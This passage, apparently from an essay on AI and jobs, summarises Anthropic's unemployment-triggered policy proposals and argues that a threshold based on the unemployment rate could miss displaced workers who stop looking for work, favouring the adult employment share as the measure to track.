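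Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* ties its proposals to the level of unemployment. If unemployment reached 10 percent, Anthropic would prioritize expanded unemployment insurance, with extra help for particular industries and for basic needs. At unprecedented levels, it suggests new taxes and ways of sharing the revenue, which might include a basic income or publicly owned investment funds. Anthropic is less certain about what would work in that case.

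Policies like these can fail if the statistic that triggers them misses displaced workers. If many of those workers stop looking for jobs, as the economists whom Karger and colleagues surveyed seem to expect, unemployment might never reach a 10 percent threshold. A government that tracked the share of adults in work would be less likely to miss these workers.
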